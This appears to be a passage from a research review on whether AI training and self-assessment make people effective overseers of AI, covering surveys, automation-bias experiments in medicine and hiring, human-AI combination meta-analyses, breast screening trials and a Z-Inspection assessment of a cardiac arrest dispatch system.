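The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale suggests that self-ratings can be informative. Its questions are about specific habits, such as verifying claims, and its developers checked the answers against what people then did. TrustSense could be informative too, but nobody has published that kind of check for it.

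### Self-ratings against test scores

Studies that give the same people a self-rating scale and a test usually find little connection between the two. Zhang and colleagues compared them in 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan, and found correlations of 0.07 to 0.24 between the parts of the self-rating and the parts of the test. Even at 0.24, self-ratings account for only about 6% of the variation in test scores. Measurement error lowers such correlations, but correcting for it would raise the highest one only to roughly 0.3.

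The teachers' self-ratings differed from their test scores in both directions. One group of 43 rated themselves high but had lower test scores, while another group of 59 rated themselves low despite near-average scores. High and low here are relative to the other teachers, not to a standard of competence. A risk assessment that relied on self-ratings like these could reward overconfident teams and penalise modest ones.

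Zhang and colleagues analysed teachers with and without earlier AI training separately, and found a distinct overconfident group only among the trained teachers. It contained 75 of the 186 trained teachers, and their overestimation was mild. The researchers are less clear in their discussion section, where they describe overestimation as milder among trained teachers than among untrained ones. They didn't assign teachers to training, so the study cannot show that training caused the overconfidence. But an organisation should not assume that a higher self-rating after a course means higher competence.

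The sample is also limited. The researchers invited more than 2,000 teachers, and 358 completed the survey. The comparison uses the 288 who also answered the self-rating questions.

Verí combined three other studies and estimated an average correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). The exact figure is unreliable because all three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating scale. The largest study also accounts for 77% of the weight, and its reported correlation does not match its reported p-value. Without that study, the estimate is 0.107, with an interval too wide to be useful.

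Still, the individual correlations were all low, at 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05. Poor test quality is unlikely to explain the low result for AICOS-S, because its scores correlated at 0.59 with another knowledge test and only 0.05 with self-ratings.

#### Knowledge is still not oversight

A knowledge test avoids overconfidence, but it doesn't show whether someone will catch an error. Verí gives examples of people who understand language models and still accept a claim because it sounds convincing, or treat an AI agent's report that it has finished as proof that it ran the necessary checks. None of the instruments in the review tests all the skills a person needs to supervise an agent, such as limiting its permissions, recovering from its mistakes and checking its work independently.

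Verí suggests assessing these abilities separately, with rules that prevent strength in one from offsetting weakness in another. Someone who let an agent change files during a read-only task would fail, however well they did on the knowledge test. A hospital could apply the same idea to its team by requiring everyone who uses the scan reader alone to pass. This would deal with the night-shift doctor better than an average does. But nobody has tested whether Verí's rules lead to better decisions about who is ready, and a badly chosen pass mark could exclude capable people.

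Some researchers have begun to test people on realistic work. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a test for people outside IT who need to use AI in their jobs, make decisions with it and deal with problems. According to Verí, the research took place in a US Navy robotics training programme, where a job-like scenario revealed more about applied skill than generic tests did.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that AI alone does well on many of the tasks that researchers use to study people working with AI. A candidate could therefore do well on such a test by accepting everything the AI produces. To measure oversight, a test needs some cases where the AI is wrong and some where it is right, so that a candidate can't pass by accepting everything or rejecting everything.

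### What organisations say they do

Surveys of organisations ask about training, governance and testing. They can show whether the conditions for good oversight exist, but usually one senior person answers for the whole organisation.

For *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed 1,000 organisations with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. The respondents, surveyed in February and March 2024, were senior executives who knew about decisions on responsible AI. About 52% reported having a multidisciplinary team working on responsible AI, 45.5% reported an AI ethics board or equivalent, and 25% reported a dedicated executive.

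Reuel and colleagues gave each organisation two scores from 0 to 100, an organisational score for areas such as governance, leadership and training, and an operational score for specific measures against risks. The top level was reached by 9% of organisations on the organisational score, 0.8% on the operational score, and none on both. The average operational score was about 35, which corresponds to having few or no formal measures in place.

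The researchers conclude that organisations plan better than they carry out their plans. This is plausible, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. An organisation gets partial credit for governance it is still developing, but no credit for a risk measure unless it requires that measure for all relevant systems.

The results on people are less encouraging than those on committees. Respondents at 72% of organisations considered employees and users critical for spotting and reducing risks such as false output. Yet Reuel and colleagues found that ongoing training was limited and that measures concerning human interaction were the least developed. Also, 32% of organisations had too few people skilled in human-centred design.

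Respondents also answered questions about measures only for the risks they had called relevant. Only 35% chose human interaction risks, which include relying too much on AI. The other 65% skipped the questions about measures against those risks, such as training users in a system's limits, so an organisation that overlooks overreliance does not get a low score for doing nothing about it.

An outside firm recruited and rewarded the participants, so the sample may not represent large companies. Reuel and colleagues also warn that respondents may have described their organisations too favourably.

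Progress appears slow in newer figures. In a McKinsey survey for 2025, organisations averaged 2.3 on a four-level scale of responsible AI practices, up from 2 the year before, according to a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index by the law firm Burges Salmon. At level 2 an organisation is still integrating the practices, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place.

Protiviti's *From Obligation to Opportunity* cites a 2026 survey by DataCamp and YouGov in which 42% of enterprises provided basic AI and data training at scale, while nearly 60% of leaders reported a skills gap. DataCamp sells such training and Protiviti is a consultancy, so both benefit if the gap looks large. The 42% figure also measures whether enterprises offered training, not what employees learned.

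#### Testing AI in US hospitals

An AI tool that worked well elsewhere may do worse on a hospital's own patients, and staff who don't know its local error rate have little basis for deciding when to doubt it. The best data on whether hospitals test these tools locally come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. In the 2023 survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, but many did not test them on their own data, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

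*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the situation had improved by 2024. The table covers hospitals that used predictive AI, 1,696 in the 2023 sample and 1,587 in the 2024 sample.

| Type of check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 | Did not know, 2024 |
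|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes a survey question about whether the model had been evaluated with data from the hospital or its health system. A yes could mean a thorough study or a quick check, and it doesn't show whether the model passed or whether clinicians heard the result.

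The "did not know" column is worrying because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has checked a model for bias, the clinicians who use it may not know either. The response rate was 51% in 2024, and hospitals that test their models carefully may have been more willing to reply, even though Chang and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as hospital size and location.

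The survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Hospitals most often named a dedicated committee or task force (66%), followed by department leaders (60%), and 41% named IT staff. Evaluating a model is different from supervising its use on a patient, so these answers don't show whether a competent person oversees each decision. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group, so an AI_TAF assessor would often have no single obvious owner to score.

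The 2024 questions about testing covered only predictive AI, and hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2,203 hospitals from the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate. They found that 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, in 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. Clinicians have to notice when those notes are wrong, and the 2024 testing figures don't show how well hospitals have checked them.

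## Experiments on training and human oversight

Unlike questionnaires and surveys, experiments can show whether trained people notice an AI's wrong answers. In several experiments, the researchers planted the errors.

### How researchers measure reliance

Measuring only how often people agree with an AI treats accepting wrong advice the same as accepting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that took into account whether the advice was right. This makes it possible to identify *over-reliance* (accepting wrong advice) and *under-reliance* (rejecting right advice).

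Ten of the experiments used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and may then change their mind. The measures cover only the cases where that choice matters:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the person switches to the right advice ÷ all cases where the person starts wrong and the advice is right
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the person keeps their right answer ÷ all cases where the person starts right and the advice is wrong

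Ideally both would be 100%. A person who accepts everything has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide real numbers. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, then showed them the answer and sources from CORA, an AI tool that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The published totals imply the following counts for the 736 decisions:

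| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Physician's final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 467 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 |

RAIR is 110 ÷ (110 + 61) = 64.3%, and RSR is 31 ÷ (31 + 17) = 64.6%. The physicians were clearly using some judgement, but they missed about a third of the opportunities on each measure.

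Other definitions of over-reliance give very different results for the same decisions. When CORA was wrong, the physicians' final answer was also wrong in 61 of 92 cases (66%), but in 44 of those they had been wrong before they saw CORA's answer. In the 48 cases where they started right, they changed to a wrong answer after seeing CORA's in 17 (35%). A formula in the review by Raees and Papangelis divides those 17 by all the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, which gives 6–8%. The result is a range because a physician and CORA may have picked different wrong answers. An assessor who reads that staff "over-rely in 8% of cases" needs to know which definition the researchers used.

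Neither RAIR nor RSR shows whether the tool would do better alone. CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%). In the terms of the hospital example, the physicians caught 34% of its errors (*c*) and overruled 10% of its right answers (*w*). They would have had to catch more than 73% of the errors to be more accurate than CORA alone.

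Most studies of reliance provide limited evidence about professionals. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and about a third used a simulated AI.

### Experience and general training

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

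| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The groups barely differ in the middle column, which confirms that a test of oversight needs cases where the AI is wrong.

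The experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, which was given a deliberately high error rate of 30%. A real product with fewer errors would cause fewer wrong ratings.

#### Trained physicians with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

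Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. Those given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given faulty advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the faulty-advice group's cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases may have been about 28 points. Around 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read a faulty recommendation could have been even larger.

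The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not make physicians immune to wrong advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

The same problem affects a more encouraging trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. All participants had received AI training before the researchers gave half of them access to a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with access scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%. The researchers conclude that AI education is critical, but both groups had been trained, so the comparison measured the effect of access rather than training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

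*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises earlier trials by Goh and colleagues. In one, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In another, 92 physicians made decisions about managing patients. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent work suggests stronger benefits when AI is combined with AI literacy training.

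However, the trials differed in much more than training. Physicians without AI scored 74% in Goh's diagnostic trial and 42.6% in the trial in Pakistan, so the second group had far more room to improve, which can produce large gains by itself. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model listed the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

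To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign the course itself and then give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice. None of these medical trials did so.

### Practice with feedback

A general course teaches people that AI makes mistakes. People who practise the actual task and are told the right answer after each case can also learn which mistakes a particular tool makes.

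Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 earlier papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback.

Berger and colleagues compared each human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. They measured the difference in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), with negative values meaning the combination did worse. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, *g* was −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, it was +0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because people can learn which explanations to believe only if they find out which answers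 were right.

These are comparisons between different studies, and none of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random. The result for feedback with explanations is based on only 24 effect sizes. People also don't always learn from experience. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which participants failed to learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

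Feedback may also be hard to arrange at work. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a patient had cancer, and for some patients may never find out. A hospital could instead let clinicians practise on old scans with known diagnoses, including some that its tool gets wrong.

In *Get ready for automated driving using Virtual Reality*, Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda (2018) randomly assigned 60 people to learn about an automated car from a user manual, a basic simulator or a virtual reality headset. Everyone then drove an advanced simulator in which the car asked them to take back control. The type of training affected how they performed in these takeovers. A record that listed everyone only as "trained" would have hidden this difference. However, the test followed soon after the training, and drivers in a simulator are probably more alert than commuters who have used the system for a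 year.

### Judging first, and warnings about errors

Another approach is to change what people see and when they see it. If clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, they at least have their own to compare it with.

Some evidence supports this. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but were more susceptible to its errors when its output came early and with little help interpreting it. Raees and Papangelis also list *cognitive forcing* among the methods that improved reliance. These designs make people think before they accept an answer, for example by requiring them to decide first.

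A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in 2026, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they received it as a first or a second opinion. Neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone. The order may therefore matter less for average accuracy than for the minority of cases where the AI is wrong.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's gives limited protection against its errors. All physicians in the CORA study answered first. When CORA was wrong and they thought none of its sources supported it, physicians who were initially right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, and physicians who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, citations appear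 to be a poor safeguard if people can see support in them that isn't there. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

A warning about the particular case may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians who already had AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, and three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they saw a traffic light and a score based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence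 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial is good evidence that a tool's design can change how well people with training use it, but it doesn't show which of the two cues helped. The traffic light may also work less well outside the trial, because other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted but make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own.

### Overseers and discriminatory advice

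Article 14 of the AI Act relies on human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would correct an AI that discriminates. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

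Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times in a row. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how each had performed. Participants earned more if they chose well. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- no AI
- a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality
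- a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans

The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not help much. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Without AI, participants had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. The generic AI led participants to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians.

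Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Participants rejected much of the AI's advice, but it still influenced them enough to pass on its discrimination. They also lost accuracy, since most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. An organisation that counts overrides as proof of effective oversight would have wrongly judged this oversight effective.

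The payment scheme limits the result. It rewarded participants for choosing good performers but not for fairness, so they had little reason to correct the generic AI. These incentives may still be realistic. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, along with monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, though the experiment did not test these measures.

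### Whether people and AI do better together

The physicians who used CORA did better than they had alone but worse than CORA alone. This is the usual pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

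The average conceals a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

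These results suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, knowledge of the task is an important part of readiness, and an overseer who is worse at the task than the AI will struggle even if they know a lot about AI in general.

The same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, in October 2026. They had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and the latest run covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on small samples, so some errors may remain, but the agreement with the earlier analysis is reassuring because the two share almost no studies.

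Some people can improve on an AI that outperforms them. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either did alone. The researchers attribute this to a skill that combines getting information from the AI, checking for errors and relying on it to the right degree. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger one would be harder to improve on.

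#### A trial with real patients

People can also ignore advice that would have helped. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant in 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without the assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The assistant read the officers' notes during the consultation and raised a red alert when it classified something in them as wrong or harmful.

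Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Any benefit was therefore probably modest. However, the officers with AI wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

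An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision justified in only 284 cases. Training these officers to be more sceptical of AI could have made them follow good advice even less often.

Another trial looked for signs that physicians were copying an AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could hardly distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by physicians who didn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the physicians noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

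### Dividing the work

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but could have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this finding is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

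The strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

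Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and false positives hardly rose (1.5% against 1.4%). Detecting more cancers is only useful if they are cancers that matter, so the trial also followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result met the trial's criterion for showing that the AI procedure was no worse. The AI procedure also caught a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), with no loss of specificity.

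MASAI and the 2023 experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, measured different things, so their results need not conflict. The experiment showed what happens when the AI is wrong, while MASAI showed the overall result at the rate at which a real product is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports both. In its randomised trial, adopting a wrong AI answer harmed only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so about one in ten of its errors did harm. The overall figure was low largely because the model was accurate.

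MASAI tested a whole procedure with one AI product in one country. It cannot show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the images, or whether less experienced radiologists would do as well.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a system which hands each case to either a person or an AI must identify the cases where each is better. This becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible to do fully if the person relies on information the system has no access to. For example, a clinician may know that a shadow on a scan comes from an old operation. A rule that accepts every confident AI answer, as in READY, would never give the clinician the chance to mention it. MASAI avoided much of this problem because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

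### Which parts of readiness change results

Workflow design has the best evidence because researchers have tested it in randomized experiments. MASAI changed who read which mammograms, and Qazi and colleagues changed what physicians saw beside each recommendation. Both changes improved results without extra training.

The evidence for task-specific practice is weaker but promising. Experience reduced the damage from wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment, and combinations of people and AI did better in studies that gave people feedback as well as explanations. Researchers still need to assign feedback at random to find out whether it causes the improvement.

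General AI training is the safeguard with the least support. Trained physicians scored about 14 points lower when half of the advice they received was faulty, and none of these medical trials compared them with untrained colleagues. A course may still be a sensible first step, particularly for staff who have never used such tools. But AI_TAF can lower every risk by one level when a team's maturity score improves, and these experiments give no reason to expect a course to reduce risk that much. A hospital with a limited budget would probably do better to have a second reader check its riskiest scans and let its clinicians practise on cases that its own tool gets wrong.

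## Case reports from diagnostic tools

A case report follows a real tool in the organisation that builds or uses it, so it can uncover problems that researchers would not have planned to test in an experiment. Z-Inspection produces such reports by having a team of clinicians, engineers, ethicists and lawyers examine one AI system in its setting. It turns ethical reflection into a step-by-step procedure with written results, whereas trustSense only has teams rate how well they follow ethical principles.

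The method began in late 2018 as a university project. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) recall in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* that some computer scientists wanted to apply the EU expert group's guidelines to an actual system. They could judge its technical properties but not the medical or ethical questions, so they recruited people who could. The group has since assessed several healthcare tools and a system that monitors heathland from satellite images.

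### How Z-Inspection works

During set-up, the team checks its members for conflicts of interest and agrees with the system's owners on the limits of the assessment. They establish who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results and whether it will leave out any important stakeholders. The choice of experts matters because a team without a nurse, for example, may overlook a problem that any nurse would notice.

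**Assessment.** This phase has four tasks, which the team can repeat as it learns more:

1. Write scenarios that describe how people would use the system, what each of them wants and what could go wrong. The scenarios are invented, but the team bases them on how the service really works.
2. List ethical, technical and legal issues. Experts describe these in their own words, so that the guidelines don't limit what they look for.
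3. Match each issue to one of the guidelines' four principles, then to one of the seven requirements and a more specific sub-requirement.
4. Check the claims that the developers and owners make about the system against evidence.

**Resolution.** The team recommends changes and suggests how to handle conflicts between values. If necessary, it also plans later checks, because a system that met the requirements at launch may stop meeting them.

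The team also looks for *tensions*, where pursuing one value makes it harder to achieve another. A published catalogue of common tensions, such as accuracy against explainability, helps members with no background in ethics. The team calls a tension a *true dilemma* if it would arise in any AI system for the same problem, and a *dilemma in practice* if it comes from this particular system's features. A *false dilemma* is a tension that a known technical procedure can resolve.

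### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. The chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation, and a dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to start chest compressions (CPR). Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests. Arrests make up only about 1% of calls, so each dispatcher handles 10 to 20 a year.

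The system turns speech into text and looks for patterns in the questions and answers. If a caller says that the patient is unconscious and has blue lips, for instance, it displays an alert. An earlier version also used background sounds, because gasping breaths are a strong sign of cardiac arrest. But passing buses and scraping chairs set off too many false alerts, so the developers made the system ignore background noise. The system never rules out cardiac arrest, and dispatchers are free to ignore its alerts.

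#### How well the system and the dispatchers did

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested the system on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The system processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were confirmed cardiac arrests.

| Measure | AI system | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
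| Other calls correctly ruled out | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected cardiac arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Only 17.8% of the system's alerts were correct, a low figure compared with its other results, because cardiac arrests are rare. The system gave false alerts in 2.6% of calls that did not involve a cardiac arrest, which produced about 4,400 false alerts, compared with about 940 correct ones.

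The system found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but seeing its alerts did not clearly help them recognise more. Blomberg and colleagues showed dispatchers the alerts for a random half of the calls it flagged and hid them for the rest. Among the flagged calls that turned out to be real cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert appeared about 20 seconds before they did.

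The trial does not rule out a benefit. Its counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points in the share of cardiac arrests recognised to a rise of 7 points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests that the system found, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on the calls without them.

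Still, dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests with an alert on the screen. They would have missed about 30 at the other group's rate, so the alerts seem to have prevented only about a quarter of the misses.

If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full emergency response, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 ambulances for each extra cardiac arrest. Generally fewer than 10% of these patients survive, so recognising 54 more arrests would not mean 54 more survivors. An ambulance on a false alarm is also unavailable to someone else.

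#### Whether the dispatchers were ready

The lead researcher had introduced the system at four staff meetings, each with an hour of training, and then spent a month at the dispatch centre answering questions while dispatchers tried it. Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have provided more education so that dispatchers would follow the alerts more often.

More training might have helped, but the trial didn't test it. Dispatchers also had good reason to be sceptical, because they saw more than four false alerts for every correct one. Training could not have changed that ratio. Blomberg and colleagues also recommend making the system more specific, which would reduce the proportion of false alerts.

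Zicari and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Dispatchers may have seen the system as a way to expose their mistakes, grown tired of false alerts or not noticed the display. The display may also not have been urgent enough because dispatchers had helped design it. The assessment did not test any of these explanations, and it is inconsistent about the last one. It describes workshops in which dispatchers helped design the alert but later states that they were not involved in the system's design.

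Nobody compared individual dispatchers, partly because the researchers did not want to jeopardise the dispatchers' cooperation. Each dispatcher also handled too few cardiac arrests for a reliable comparison. So the case provides good evidence about dispatchers as a group, but does not show which of them needed help.

#### The issues and tensions

About 30 people took part in the assessment phase. Zicari and colleagues report that finding issues was easy but stopping was hard. The participants split into four working groups, for ethics, law, healthcare and machine learning, so that no single view would influence everyone. They then merged their results into ten issues at a workshop.

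| Issue | EU requirement |
|---|---|
| It is unclear whether dispatchers may reject an alert and whether they must justify it | Human agency and oversight |
| Only dispatchers gave consent to the trial, not callers or patients | Human agency and oversight |
| The system may expose callers' and patients' personal data | Privacy and data governance |
| The training data may not cover enough languages, accents and voices | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
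| The trials lacked a diverse group of patients and dispatchers | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| False alerts may harm patients or take resources from others | Technical robustness and safety |
| The model may be open to cyberattacks | Technical robustness and safety |
| It is unclear whether the system is a medical device and whether anyone has assessed its safety properly | Technical robustness and safety |
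| Dispatchers cannot see why the system raised an alert | Transparency |
| The system's benefit is unclear | Societal and environmental wellbeing |

The matching forced the groups to agree on a common list but lost some nuance. It also left none of the ten issues under accountability, even though the paper discusses at length who would be liable if a dispatcher ignored a correct alert or if the system was defective.

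The team also listed nine tensions and called eight of them true dilemmas, which seems too many. For example, it treats fairness versus accuracy as a dilemma for any such system, because the system may be accurate on average but less accurate for minorities. But the team also recommends using more representative training data, which could make the system both fairer and more accurate.

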